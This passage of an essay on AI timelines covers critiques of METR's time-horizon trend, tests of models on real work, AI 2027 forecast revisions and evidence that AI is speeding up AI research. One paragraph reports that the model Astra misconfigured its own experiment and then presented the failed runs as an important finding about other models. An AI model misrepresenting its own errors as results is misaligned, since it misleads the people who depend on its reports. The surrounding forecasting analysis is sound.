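In the most thorough outside check, University of California, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A jump in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from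 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

The flat stretch mainly affects GPT-4-era models, whose horizons fall inside it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated the models' abilities directly, without converting them to human time, the results followed METR's chart almost exactly. They are warning about future horizons, because the suite they studied contained no task longer than about 30 hours and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in step with length beyond that. Another flat stretch would make the horizon shoot up without much real progress, while a steep one would make it stall even if models kept improving.

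They also note that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of tasks and used an expert's figure instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such uncertainty matters. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because tasks that some experts fail are harder than the times from successful attempts suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

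Even a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the recent rate. A bias that grows with task length would matter more, because it would also make the doubling time wrong. For example, if METR hired stronger experts for the harder tasks, it would understate how long those tasks take. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

METR's data support a fast recent rate of growth, but they can't show how long it will last. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the data. They fit the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR has rejected a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing, but it acknowledges that the early part of such a curve looks exponential.

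### Tests on messier work

METR uses tasks whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Developers can't easily use it to train models to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. A trend measured on checkable tasks could therefore overstate progress on other tasks.

METR's November update included some tasks of the second kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so the first task sets a high standard, but AGI would have to meet it.

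In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks that its employees do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find context and use tools, and Epoch graded their output by the standards it sets for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

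That does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements first. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test with those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard.

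The October failures that Hong and colleagues describe give some idea of what is missing. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. That was bad judgment, and more background about Epoch would probably not have prevented it, since the mistake was in Astra's own setup.

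Fable's failure is closer to Patel's complaint. It had many examples of Epoch's graphic style within the session but failed to draw the right lesson from them, and it produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one. Better notes or a longer context window won't help much with failures like this, because they only preserve information that the model already isn't using well. These two cases come from one organization, though, and don't show how common each kind of failure is.

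Even in programming, models fall short when the standard is closer to real use. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October, grades a change to a program on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

AI companies have also begun to publish data on their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on November 18, measures how coding agents perform inside the company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. If 46% is close enough to 50%, the 50% horizon for this work is a few hours,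 or a twentieth to a tenth of the work week in METR's update.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the comparison at 80% reliability and finds a larger gap. For the same models, horizons based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply and 41 times as long as Google's data imply. By his figures, OpenAI's 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

The 80% comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he converted their scores on Epoch's general capabilities index into horizons. METR's 80% horizons are also less reliable than its 50% ones. METR (2026) explains that both come from the same simple curve, so doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Moss thinks METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. Real requests are also sometimes impossible, and if a fifth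 of them were, no model could reach 80% at any length. The gap at 50% does not depend on these problems, and it is still large.

Anthropic has not published comparable data, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Finishing more tasks doesn't automatically produce more finished products either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Before a release, people still have to decide what to build, review the code and make sure the parts work together. If people remain responsible for these steps, faster coding mostly adds to the work waiting for them. Some of the extra code may also be worth little.

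### Are the real-work scores catching up?

There is good evidence that these scores are rising too, which could mean that real work simply trails the benchmarks by a year or two. In February, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tested AI on his own tasks, and it failed all of them. By October, Epoch had dropped one simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

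METR's trials with software developers point the same way. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on projects they knew well, with AI allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. They took about 19% longer with AI. In a follow-up late that year, returning developers took about 18% less time with it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which reanalyzes both trials, gives little weight to the second because only nine developers returned and METR itself warned about who had chosen to take part. The first result is also fragile, since one reasonable method gives an interval that just includes zero. Still, the change is in the direction one would expect if better models were starting to help even people with years of context on their projects.

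In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said that agents were succeeding more often at increasingly complex work. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

Scores like Epoch's can also make automation look further away than it is. An employer gains little from a model that does two thirds of a task acceptably, because someone has to find and fix the rest. Once the model meets the standard expected of an employee, the employer can hand over the whole task. Steady improvement may therefore produce years of modest effects, followed by rapid automation of one task after another.

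How much the gap delays AGI depends on whether it stays the same size. Suppose Naam's figure for OpenAI is right, and the horizon for real work is always 33 times shorter than METR's. That is about five doublings, so agents would reach any given horizon on real work about 18 months after reaching it on the benchmark at the recent rate, or about three years after at the old one. If the real-work horizon is also growing more slowly, the delay gets longer every year. Naam argues that this is happening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But his evidence covers only four months at one company, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

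## How do forecasters turn trends and missing capabilities into dates?

A forecaster who extends a trend to AGI has to decide how to account for abilities that the trend may not capture. Forecasters with short timelines usually add no extra years for these abilities. Some think ordinary engineering will produce them soon, and others think AI will speed up the research needed to produce them.

### Unhobbling

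Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the engineering argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the path to AGI. He estimated that the computing power used for training was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms added the equivalent of another threefold, for a combined effect of about ten times more computing power each year. To this he added "unhobbling", which means removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a chatbot is hobbled if it has to answer a hard math problem immediately, without working through the steps. OpenAI's models had gone from roughly a preschooler's level to a smart high-school student's in four years, and he thought that another jump of this kind made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

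He expected three more gains from unhobbling, according to *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*. Developers would give models time to think, let them use computers as people do, and "onboard" them like new hires by putting the right documents in their context windows. On this view, giving a model enough to read would provide much of what Patel calls continual learning.

Within months, OpenAI released o1-preview, which had time to think, and the planning scores jumped. Agents now use computers too. Onboarding has worked less well. For example, Fable drew a cluttered chart in Epoch's test despite having many examples in its context. Unhobbling can only release abilities a model already has, so it does little for a model that is bad at learning from experience.

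### Faster research

Kokotajlo's reply to Patel holds even if continual learning is a hard problem. In the exchange, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Kokotajlo pointed out that he and Patel agreed on most of the schedule. He expected a superhuman coder in early 2028 and considered that roughly equivalent to Patel's milestone of AI that does his taxes. Their only serious disagreement was about continual learning, which Patel expected in 2032 and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028.

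He argued that algorithms would improve faster once AI had automated coding, and faster still once it had automated the rest of AI research. An invention that seems likely to come in 2032 could then arrive before the end of 2028.

Suppose AI automates coding at the start of 2028, when continual learning is still four years away at the ordinary pace of research. Continual learning then arrives at the start of 2032 if the pace doesn't change, in 2030 if research goes twice as fast, and in 2029 if it goes four times as fast. Kokotajlo's date requires research to go slightly more than four times as fast on average.

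This arithmetic fails for any step that depends on slow feedback from the real world. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan largely accepts that self-driving cars and travel-booking agents are limited in this way. Developers have to wait for these products to fail in real conditions, and customers may not want to test them. If one of the four years is spent waiting and the other three years of research go four times as fast, continual learning arrives in late 2029 instead of at the start of that year. If two years are spent waiting, it arrives in mid-2030. Some waiting seems likely, because finding out whether a model improves over six months on the job may take months.

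### The AI 2027 authors' changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes this acceleration in a fictional scenario where continual learning arrives gradually. In early 2027, the leading company fine-tunes its model every week and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from the model's own work. By the middle of the year, researchers have replaced this clumsy method with a more elegant one. Cursor's frequent updates to its coding model already resemble the earlier method, but nobody has demonstrated the later one in a frontier model.

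*AI 2027* is named for the year its authors considered the single most likely, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, when AI systems doing AI research make progress extremely fast, had moved to 2028 by publication. Others on the team had medians between the later 2020s and the early 2030s. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

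Over the rest of 2025 the forecasts got longer. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, moved his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2031 to 2035, partly because he had corrected errors in his forecasting model. In December the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a new model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The authors' medians for that milestone have since moved earlier:

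| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Brendan Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | – | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | – | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

The December model extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length an Automated Coder would need. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster growth in those horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, this lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

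By August the group trusted time horizons less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The wait for an Automated Coder is then

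D × log₂((u* − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

where u₀ is the uplift today, u* is the uplift at the milestone, and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. His final date was earlier, partly because the full forecasting model lets growth speed up as AI automates more of the work.

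Today's uplift is hard to measure, and the forecast date depends a good deal on it. METR's study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in a company survey in April. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2029 if the uplift is 1.2 and in September 2027 if it is 4.

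The authors also made a forecast from AI companies' revenue. For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

These forecasters account for missing capabilities mainly by adjusting their forecasts by hand. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland moves his forecast later to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the forecasting model and for the chance that data become a bottleneck. Halstead worries that poor judgment or poor alignment will hold back AIs with good enough technical skills. He cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Neither lists continual learning by name. Lifland's 80% range, June 2027 to October 2070,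 allows for a serious obstacle, but that possibility hardly affects his median.

All of these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November the group made a bigger change, mostly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal benchmark results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered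 more in late 2025.

The headline figure is based on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Many of the benchmarks have clear right answers, so they share the time horizon's weakness.

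Outsiders can't check the rest of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. That reading fails once the unreleased models are included. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. This is unfortunate for this debate because a lack of continual learning would be one candidate bottleneck.

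Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling what researchers get done, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, along with growing computing power. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

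By the same formula, for Kokotajlo's mechanism to produce the quadruple speed in the continual-learning example, researchers would have to get 16 times as much done, and still more as ideas get harder to find. Anthropic may already have achieved a good part of that increase, if Cotra's assumptions and the staff's reports are about right. A tenfold speedup is hard to reconcile with the modest success rates of OpenAI's agents when they work alone. But people who use AI all day can choose the tasks it does well and correct its mistakes, so they may gain much more than those success rates suggest.

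Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. By this measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, they had judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, but that comparison covered many predictions, while the November one covered only how much AI speeds up AI progress.

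Kokotajlo and his co-authors all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. That second milestone is much closer to AGI and would require continual learning or a full substitute.

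Their methods put the Superhuman AI Researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from rerunning their model and keeping only the simulations that match METR's acceleration figure. The latest comes from extrapolating the speedup that employees report. Most of the simpler methods are conservative in that they leave out any further acceleration. But they call the METR report their biggest single source of evidence, and the case for 2027 is much weaker if the true acceleration is closer to 1.4 than to 2. They published quickly, warned of possible errors, and had not worked out why their earlier model was wrong.

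### The case for later dates

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI, has argued for much longer timelines. In an April 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), he gave a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work. His median for when US economic growth will exceed 5% a year was 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

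He saw no trend that implied AI would automate everything within two or three years, and he doubted that AI research could keep accelerating through better software alone. He also expected agents to struggle with skills that people find easy, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Mechanize's version of the argument is about data. The internet supplied a huge amount of free text for training language models, but there is no comparable record of people doing jobs on a computer. In a passage that Patel quoted, the company compares this to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. If each kind of work needs its own training data, automating the economy will take longer because it includes so many kinds of work.

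METR's assessment is evidence against Erdil's doubts about acceleration, since growth in computing power did not explain the faster progress at Anthropic. It has much less bearing on the data problem. A company can generate endless practice in programming and mathematics, but not in running a sales team. The forecasts of 2027 and the mid-2040s also differ partly because they are for different milestones. A system that does AI research better than people would still need time to spread through every kind of remote work, although it could presumably help collect the data.

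A critic on the forum LessWrong made a bear case for AI progress based on four things AI seemed persistently bad at: innovation, reliability, problems that don't fit a template, and making further progress the longer it works on a problem. AI's recent mathematical results are strong evidence that it isn't generally unable to innovate and that, at least in mathematics, it can solve problems that don't fit a template. The failures that OpenAI and Epoch have recorded fit better with the other two weaknesses, in reliability and sustained progress. Another user replied that these two are the same weakness, a lack of skills such as planning and noticing when one is stuck, which would make them easier to fix together.

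Greenblatt has stayed between these camps. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published earlier in 2026, he raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He expected the fastest progress on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Its former head of research, Bob McGrew, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that no further breakthrough is required.

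### Surveys and past forecasts

In an early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question was not about timing, however. Someone can think that AGI needs a new method and still expect researchers to find it in two years, which is roughly Hassabis's view.

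Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, compared predictions with about 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated AI most. Experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

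Some forecasts have greatly underestimated progress. On a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, most participants expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Todd was more bullish than most about the mathematics test FrontierMath, yet he predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

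He attributes many of his wrong forecasts to one mistake about trends. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old rate and the new one, but the faster rate continued.

Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted only $38 billion for the largest company in September, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

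Forecasters' record on benchmarks is a reason to expect technical milestones earlier than they predict, but most were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.
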